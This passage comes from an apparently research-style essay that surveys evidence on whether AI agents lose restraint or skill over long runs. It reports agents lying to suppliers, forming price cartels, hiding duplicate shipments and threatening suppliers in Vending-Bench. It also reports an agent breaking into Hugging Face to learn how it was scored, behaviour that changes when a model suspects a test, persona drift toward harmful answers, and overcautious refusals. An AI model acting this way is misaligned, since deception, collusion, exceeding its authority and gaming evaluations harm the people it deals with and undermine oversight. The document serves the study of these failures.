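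In most of these cases, restraint and competence failed together. An agent that repeats the same call is not pursuing a deletion very skilfully, even if it eventually attempts one. It looks more like the clerk that pays some invoices twice and skips others than the clerk that carefully evades the sign-off rule. Still, a confused agent with permission to delete medical records can do serious damage.

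Yu and colleagues blame the program around the model more than the model's judgement. The program did not treat a refusal as the end of the task, so the model had to keep choosing a next action. People who refuse a request usually stop working on it, and human records probably contain few examples of someone refusing and then facing the same decision several more times. Under such a program, a pure imitator that rightly refused would end up in an unfamiliar situation. The firm could avoid this by ending the task whenever its AI clerk declines an order.

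### Leaving the usual character

Researchers can also watch restraint weaken in long conversations. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, examined three open models trained to play a helpful assistant. They took each model's average internal activity when it answered as itself and subtracted the average when it played other characters, drawn from a list of 275 that included ghosts, pirates and lawyers. The difference was a direction, somewhat like Karvonen's skill vector for chess, along which they could track how far a model had moved from its usual character.

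Other AI models then played the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models stayed close to their usual character when they helped with code or writing, but moved away from it when users described emotional troubles or pressed them about their own awareness. In one conversation, Llama 3.3 70B eventually endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind.

Lu and colleagues tested whether models give more harmful answers when they are further from their usual character. They asked models to play a role in one turn, then asked a harmful question in the next, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack. Models that had moved further away gave more harmful answers, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. The role also mattered, since models playing demons gave more harmful answers than models playing angels, though both were about equally far from the usual character.

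Lu and colleagues measured skill only when testing a remedy, not as the models drifted from their usual character. The remedy stops a model's internal activity from moving too far in the wrong direction. It cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of maths, general knowledge, instruction-following and emotional intelligence. This suggests that developers can strengthen restraint in these models without weakening skill. It doesn't establish that a model keeps its skill when restraint weakens by itself, because the skill tests were mostly ordinary tasks, which tend to keep models in their usual character.

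This movement also differs from an imitator's drift, in which errors accumulate and would not usually disappear so easily. A user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in the model's position on the next turn, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends more on what the user has just said than on where it was before. In one case, they told a model to play a broker of inside information, and it gave unethical advice at first. After several requests for practical explanations, it returned to its usual range, and it then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the reruns.

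A model talking to itself is closer to a drifting imitator, since no user pulls it back. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes an experiment in which Llama 2 70B moved significantly away from its assigned character within eight rounds of such a conversation. But we can't tell from a change of character alone whether the model became less skilful, or even less restrained.

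### How far training in restraint carries over

Anthropic's results suggest that whether restraint trained in one kind of situation carries over to another depends on what the training teaches. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples. They then measured how often each copy chose to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime in fictional dilemmas.

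| Further training | Bad option taken |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Declining temptations similar to those in the test | 15% |
| Declining similar temptations, with reasoning about values | about 3% |
| The same with nearly three times as much data | about 1% |
| Advising users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | about 1% |

The advice in the last row differed much more from the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. Yet training on this advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much material about temptations like those in the test, and it also led to better behaviour in a broader automated audit. The quality of the reasoning was crucial. Before training, Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, a statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that rewriting, the rate was 19%.

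This fits Krueger's point that a record of behaviour doesn't establish the reasons for it. A language model has a better chance of learning those reasons than a model trained only on purchasing logs, because its training text also includes people arguing at length about honesty and authority.

The dilemmas tested conduct but not skill, so they can't show whether restraint or skill would last longer. They do count against the view that restraint never carries over to distant situations.

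Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is less optimistic. Writing for an Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, Lindsey reports that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who also found narrow effects. When Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 directly on temptations like those in the test, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer kind of training.

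In one experiment, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* measured both skill and conduct in three copies of a model that had learnt to predict text. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AIs choosing to behave well and another on 230,000 about AIs choosing to behave badly, and gave the third no extra documents. All three then had the same training in maths, code and reasoning, with no safety training. They ended up about equally good at difficult science questions and competitive programming.

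On multiple-choice questions about scenarios like those in the documents, the copy trained on documents about good AIs behaved best and the copy trained on documents about bad AIs behaved worst. In more realistic chats, those two copies behaved about equally well on average, and both did better than the third. When the three copies acted as agents, their behaviour did not differ significantly. The effect of the training therefore faded as the tests became less like the documents, while skill stayed the same.

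This isn't quite a case of skill outlasting restraint, because all three copies had extensive training in skill but learned about character from a fairly small set of documents. The bad lessons faded too, so the experiment gives no particular reason to expect misconduct in unfamiliar situations. It mainly suggests that reading about how AIs behave may have little lasting effect on a model's own behaviour after a lot of other training.

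Other methods have generalised further with little loss of skill. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods to reduce ten failings, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a separate benchmark, in multi-turn audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they largely preserved general ability. But as Anthropic acknowledges, the researchers did not test whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Kutasov and colleagues' gains did survive reinforcement learning, but only on tasks meant to make the model harmless.

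### Restraint learnt only from text

Nearly all the language models in these experiments are post-trained, so some of their restraint comes from training that a pure imitator never has. When such a model starts to cheat, it may be losing a habit that its developers added while keeping anything it learnt from people. Post-training may even have encouraged the cheating, because reinforcement learning on programming tasks often rewards code that passes tests. An imitator of programmers is never rewarded for this. For both reasons, these experiments may exaggerate how easily an imitator would lose its restraint. They could also understate it, because post-training may be what led Claude Opus 5.5 to report the faulty test every time, and a pure imitator would lack that protection.

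The two kinds of restraint seem to be related. Lu and colleagues took the direction they had found in post-trained models and used it to alter the internal activity of two base models, which had been trained only to predict text. Shifting that activity towards the assistant end of the direction made the base models more often complete descriptions of themselves in the voice of therapists, consultants and other helpful people. The assistant character therefore appears to draw on kinds of people that the models had already learnt from human writing. This makes evidence from post-trained models somewhat more relevant to imitators, although Lu and colleagues didn't test whether a base model's restraint weakens over a long run.

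Kutasov and colleagues suspect that models fall back on what they learnt from text wherever their safety training has gaps. A model facing a dilemma unlike those in its safety training would then treat it as the start of a dramatic story and act as an AI in such a story would be likely to act. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the dilemma had a name other than Claude, which suggests that some of its restraint depended on playing the character its developers had trained.

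They then tried to change those expectations by training a base model further, with ordinary text prediction, on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs, then adding a small amount of general chat training. With a large, well-constructed set of documents, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, so restraint learnt by predicting text carried over, though imperfectly, to a new kind of situation. This result is more encouraging than OpenAI's, perhaps because the documents gave a fuller account of the AI's character and reasons, or because the later training differed.

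For pure imitators, the 65% matters at least as much as the improvement. If Kutasov and colleagues are right about its cause, this figure supports the earlier worry that an imitator working as a purchasing clerk could infer from its emails that its character is an AI, and then behave like the AIs in fiction.

A base model can also lack restraint and still be of little use to a wrongdoer. Shah and colleagues reproduce a comparison of two models' responses to a question about how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. GPT-3, a base model, continued with more questions, including how to get away with murder. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on people's preferences, gave detailed advice. One prompt can't establish much, but here the base model's answer was less competent and therefore less harmful. InstructGPT's answer may not have been a failure to generalise, because the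 people who rated answers during training were told to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness.

Shah and colleagues also tested Gopher, a text predictor with 280 billion parameters. They showed it ten dialogues in which a computer asked a person for the value of each unknown in an expression such as j + o − 6, then worked out the answer. Every example had two unknowns. On expressions with one or three unknowns, Gopher asked the right number of questions, so it wasn't just repeating a pattern of two. But when there were no unknowns, as in 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before giving the correct answer, even though its instructions were to answer once it knew all the values.

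Gopher's arithmetic carried over to the new situation, and so did its habit of asking, which was no longer needed. A purchasing clerk making the same mistake would ask the manager to approve a box of staples. That would be annoying, but people worry most about the opposite failure, in which an imitator doesn't extend a restraint far enough. An imitator can apparently make either mistake, depending on which rule fits its examples.

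None of these tests followed a base model through a long run while measuring both skill and restraint. An experimenter could do so by giving a base model three versions of the same purchasing log, one without mistakes, one with several wrong totals and one with several skipped sign-offs. The model would continue each version for hundreds of orders, and the experimenter would check each order for correct arithmetic and any missing sign-off. If wrong totals led mainly to more wrong totals, the model would be drifting towards incompetence. If they led to skipped sign-offs while the arithmetic stayed accurate, its restraint would be failing first.

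## Observations of language-model agents in long runs

Most of the controlled tests of restraint ended after a program or two, or about fifteen turns of conversation. Longer records come mainly from businesses, usually simulated, that researchers have let language models run. All of these models are post-trained.

### A vending machine and a late delivery

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each agent $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. The agent had to find wholesalers, order stock by email, tell a helper program to fill the machine, set prices and collect the cash. Each job is easy. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages and usually used about 25 million tokens. The agent could see only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but it could keep notes.

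Each model did the task five times, and the results varied widely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock, compared with $844 for a person who tried the task once. But its worst run ended with $476, and in at least one run it sold nothing. On average, every model stopped selling before its run ended.

Many of the breakdowns began when the agent read the expected delivery date in a supplier's email and assumed on the morning of that date that the goods had arrived, when they might come later in the day. The helper program then reported that it had nothing to put in the machine. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem. Instead, one Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent declared the business closed, noticed that the $2 fee was still leaving its account, and reported the fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. For about 1,300 messages, an o3-mini agent described its actions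 instead of carrying them out. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, too early, and concluded that a supplier had cheated it. It wrote to the supplier every day with ever shorter deadlines, eventually giving one second's notice of legal action.

These runs are close to what people who expect benign failure would predict. The agents lost money through confusion, and none of these three gained anything by breaking a rule. But Haiku's emails would have harmed a real supplier, who would have received weeks of false accusations. Each threat also seems to have made a harsher one more likely, much as wrong answers led to more wrong answers when Sinha and colleagues had models add numbers.

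Agents rarely recovered. One exception was a Gemini 2.0 Flash agent, which stopped working after announcing that its business had failed. About 750 messages later, it began to narrate its own situation as a story, in which it reread an old email and realised from the date that its goods had arrived after it tried to stock them. It then restocked the machine and made some sales, so it had still been capable of the job.

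A full memory doesn't seem to explain the breakdowns. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after its 30,000-token window filled up, while Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped 86 days before its window was full. Across nine models, the correlation between the date the window filled and the date sales stopped was only 0.17. When Backlund and Petersson varied the window size for GPT-4o mini, agents with larger windows did worse. Five runs per model are too few to rule out a modest effect of memory, but a full window is unlikely to be the main cause.

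### Runs that go well or fall apart

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, concludes that runs tend either to go fairly well or to derail completely, rather than getting steadily worse with length. Researchers can't yet reliably predict what will derail a run.

The two peaks suggest that an occasional mistake changes how the agent behaves for the rest of the run, which is the possibility that makes the T²ε bound so large. Independent mistakes at a steady rate would make the runs end up fairly alike. For example, if an agent had a 1% chance of making a $10 mistake at each of 2,000 steps, it would lose between $110 and $290 in about 97% of runs.

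The evidence for two peaks is weak. Five runs are too few to show the shape of a distribution, and results in the vending business would diverge between runs even if the agent's error rate never changed, because an agent that profits early can buy more stock and a bankrupt one can't buy any. The survey also cites coding agents that show signs of strain before they fail and whose failures cluster at one stage of the task, which profits and losses can't explain. However, two peaks could come from competent misconduct as well as from breakdown, since a clerk might also evade sign-off mostly in a few runs.

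### Steadier agents that lie to suppliers

The best models have largely stopped breaking down like this. Andon Labs, Backlund and Petersson's company, now uses a longer and harsher test, *Vending-Bench 2*, in which an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year and sends or receives 3,000–6,000 messages. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The main models in the 2025 test became much less active after about 120 days, but the leading models now use their tools at a steady rate all year and show no sign of getting worse. In February 2026 Andon Labs wrote that the best models no longer struggled with long-term coherence (quoted in thezvi, *Claude Opus 4.6 Escalates Things Quickly*).

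*AutoVend* (2026) observes that the final balance in a business test shows little about why an agent succeeded or failed. The agent's emails show more. Claude Opus 4.6, which set a record balance of $8,017, invented quotes from rival suppliers to get better prices. It also organised a cartel in Vending-Bench Arena, where several agents run machines at the same location. Inc. quotes its message inviting a competitor to charge $2.50 for snacks and soft drinks and $3.00 for water. According to Futurism, it also steered competitors to expensive suppliers, then denied doing so several simulated months later.

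Later models behaved similarly. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing might violate US antitrust law but later moved towards it anyway. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged roughly those amounts. It also said that the distributor had supplied it for months, although it had been only about three weeks.

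Calculating a believable false price for each product takes some skill. But models also recall prices incorrectly, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. This is a sensible way to separate dishonesty from incompetence, although a model might still overlook a figure in its context.

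| Model | Average balance after a year | Conduct that Andon Labs reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes |
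| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Considered and rejected collusion about thirty times, but lied to suppliers and refused refunds |

The most profitable model was the honest one, so an agent can stay competent for a year without giving up its restraint. Grok's notes show how misconduct could persist once it starts. An agent that reads "hide duplicate shipments" in its notes each morning doesn't have to decide again whether to be dishonest.

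### Whether misconduct has replaced breakdown

Among the leading models in this series of tests, the typical failure seems to have moved from breakdown towards competent misconduct. Newer models don't necessarily have less restraint. Earlier models may have been just as willing to cheat but too confused to do it, since an agent that can't tell whether its stock has arrived can't run a cartel.

The test also changed. Version 2 rewards hard bargaining, and its instructions state that only the agent's bank balance will count. *Andon Labs*, an online summary of the company's work for Anthropic, reports that the instructions in the Arena have also included a threat to shut down the less profitable agents. These changes give an agent more opportunity and more reason to misbehave.

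Misconduct has not risen steadily as models improved. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, but less often than its predecessors, and had dropped their other deceptive practices. It also earned less than Opus 4.7. Andon Labs' later *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 lied about rival quotes and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies. It also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. Opus 5.5 did not collude, while GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. Conduct seems to vary at least as much with how developers trained each model as with how capable it is.

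If drift caused the lying, agents should lie more as a run goes on. Opus 5.5 sent its invented price history on day 200 of one run. But on day 6 of another, it told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00 for a soda when it was paying $1.35. Its current supplier had just refused to lower the price to $1.00, and the new supplier matched the false price. Two emails can't establish a trend, but errors had little time to accumulate by day 6. A count of lies per simulated month would be more informative.

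Another difficulty is that a model may know it is in a simulation. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on a later run, says that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench 2 and recalled details from the original paper. It suspected that supplier failures and customer complaints were traps, placed orders too small for wholesale prices, and finished twelfth. Some of that caution may have been a response to the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a different test, stating that the test was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The share of runs in which Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%.

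Awareness of being tested may be common. In 43% of automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, the version of Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards, a judge found internal signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and linked them to a choice it made. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse. In these records, a model would look safer than it is if it hides its misconduct during tests, and more dangerous than it is if it treats a simulated business as a game where bluffing hurts nobody.

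Tests with real businesses avoid that problem, and one recent test showed a lack of skill. For Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three leading models each started five online businesses with real money, such as a same-day funeral programme service. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, an average of $89 per business, because it spent little. It sold nothing and refused to accept websites' terms of service. That looks more like the clerk that stops placing orders than the one that evades the sign-off rule. But 77 hours is a short run, and finding customers for a new business is much harder than restocking a machine.

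### Rules that a summary leaves out

The software around a model can remove its restraint even if the model hasn't changed. A long-running agent eventually produces more text than its model can read at once, so the software replaces older messages with a short summary, a step developers call compaction. The survey lists compaction as a way for agents to lose safety instructions, citing an experiment in Shiyang Chen's *Governance Decay* (2026).

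Chen tested seven models on nine tasks. In each task, an early message set a rule, such as not emailing anyone outside the company. A long stretch of ordinary work followed, and then a request that the agent could fulfil only by breaking the rule. No agent broke the rule when it could see the whole history. After one round of compaction, agents broke it in 30% of runs. One task resembled the purchasing clerk's, with a rule against spending more than $100 without approval. Violations in that task rose from zero to 43%.

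The missing rule, not the length of the history, caused the violations. Chen had other models check whether the summary still contained the rule in a sample of 81 runs. The agents never broke the rule when the summary contained it, but broke it 40% of the time when the summary did not. With one model, GLM-5.1, a summary without the rule led to violations in 60% of runs, and restoring the rule reduced this to zero.

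Compaction can remove an agent's restraint while leaving its skill intact, because the two are often stored in different places. The clerk's ability to compare quotes and write orders is in its parameters, which a summary can't alter. The facts it needs for current work, such as which deliveries are due, are in the history, but the summariser tries to keep those because they help with the next step. A spending rule that hasn't come up for a week doesn't help with the next step, so the summariser may well drop it. The clerk can't work the rule out again, because nothing about purchasing implies a limit of $5,000 rather than $8,000. Without the rule, when it next needs $12,000 of paper, it will place the order promptly and correctly, as a good clerk would at a firm with no such limit.

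Restraint learned in training survives compaction better than restraint that comes only from instructions. Compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points for arbitrary company rules, but by only 6 points for norms that models often follow without instructions, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. An imitator trained on this firm's own logs would therefore probably keep asking for sign-off after its context was summarised, while a general text predictor that knew the rule only from its instructions might stop.

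A clerk that has lost a rule this way is still competent but no longer restrained by the rule. It isn't trying to evade anybody, and the firm can easily fix the problem. Repeating the rule after each summary took about 47 tokens and brought violations back to zero. Putting the rule in the system message also prevented the loss, because the software in Chen's tests preserved that message.

Compaction can also reduce an agent's skill. Opus 4.8 earned less on Vending-Bench 2 at its highest reasoning setting than at a lower one. Andon Labs suspects that it earned less because it wrote about five times as much reasoning, went through more than twice as many compactions and so forgot more. Chen's tests would not have detected such a decline, because each ended with a single action and the request contained all the information the agent needed.

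### Conversations that settle into a pattern or lose their safeguards

Drift can also settle into a stable and fairly harmless pattern. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) describes conversations between two copies of the model that had no particular task. The copies nearly always began to discuss consciousness and the nature of their own existence. By 30 turns, most conversations had shifted to expressions of gratitude and cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emojis or near silence. Anthropic had not deliberately trained the model to do this, and called it the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. The pattern also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated behavioural tests, including some that gave the model a harmful task.

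One plausible explanation is that each copy answers a warm, reflective message with a slightly warmer and more reflective one, and there is no human to change the subject. Human writing contains few conversations between two endlessly agreeable people with nothing to do, so the copies soon have little to guide them except their own recent messages. The result doesn't fit either prediction about drift well, because the copies didn't produce random text or use their skill to obtain anything. They are more like the teacher in Cohen and colleagues' experiment, which settled into silence, although that teacher was seeking a reward. When a model drifts away from a harmful task and into meditation, the drift makes it safer.

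Failures in long conversations with people can be more serious. OpenAI stated in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT might correctly direct a user to a suicide hotline when they first mention suicidal intent, but give an answer that violates its safeguards after many messages over a long period.

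OpenAI's statement is valuable because it comes from real use by a very large number of people. It describes a loss of restraint but doesn't mention a loss of fluency, which could make a harmful answer more persuasive. However, OpenAI did not say how often this happens or whether the model's other abilities decline in the same conversations. A pure imitator would also never have had these safeguards.

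### Incidents and the influence of reward

In 2026, OpenAI disclosed several incidents in which its agents acted without permission, including a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Breaking into another company's systems takes considerable skill, so this was not a benign failure in Christiano's sense. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the break-in and reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed to have done it mainly to learn how their evaluation was scored, and less to steal the answers.

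That motive makes more sense for a system trained on scores than for one trained only to copy people. Later training also seems to make a large difference. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test, based partly on the incident, of whether a model will exceed its authority when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. We would not expect such a difference between two capable models if long tasks inevitably made models less restrained.

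Reinforcement learning also gives agents much of the skill they need for long tasks. In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter language model on everyday software tasks and rewarded it only when its finished work passed every test. Its score rose by more than 50 percentage points. Like the agents that cheated on programming tests, an agent trained this way might lie to suppliers because similar conduct has earned rewards before, even if it has not drifted.

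Accurate imitation could also produce some of the same lies. People bluff about rival quotes, and an imitator told that only its bank balance matters might reasonably predict that its character would too. To test whether a long run makes lying more likely, an experimenter could take the supplier's email that Opus 5.5 answered with invented prices on day 200 and show it to many copies of the model, some with the full history and others with only the facts they need to reply. If both groups lied equally often, that would suggest the long history had not made lying more likely.

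Reported incidents can't show whether drift usually makes an imitator incompetent or competently unsafe, because they become public when something has gone wrong. A hundred forged approvals could come from a thousand runs or a hundred million, and the news reports would look much the same. Vending-Bench gives each model a set number of runs, so its counts are more useful than its most striking emails. But developers had already trained these agents to succeed, so the counts don't show how often an imitator that had never received a reward would choose to lie.
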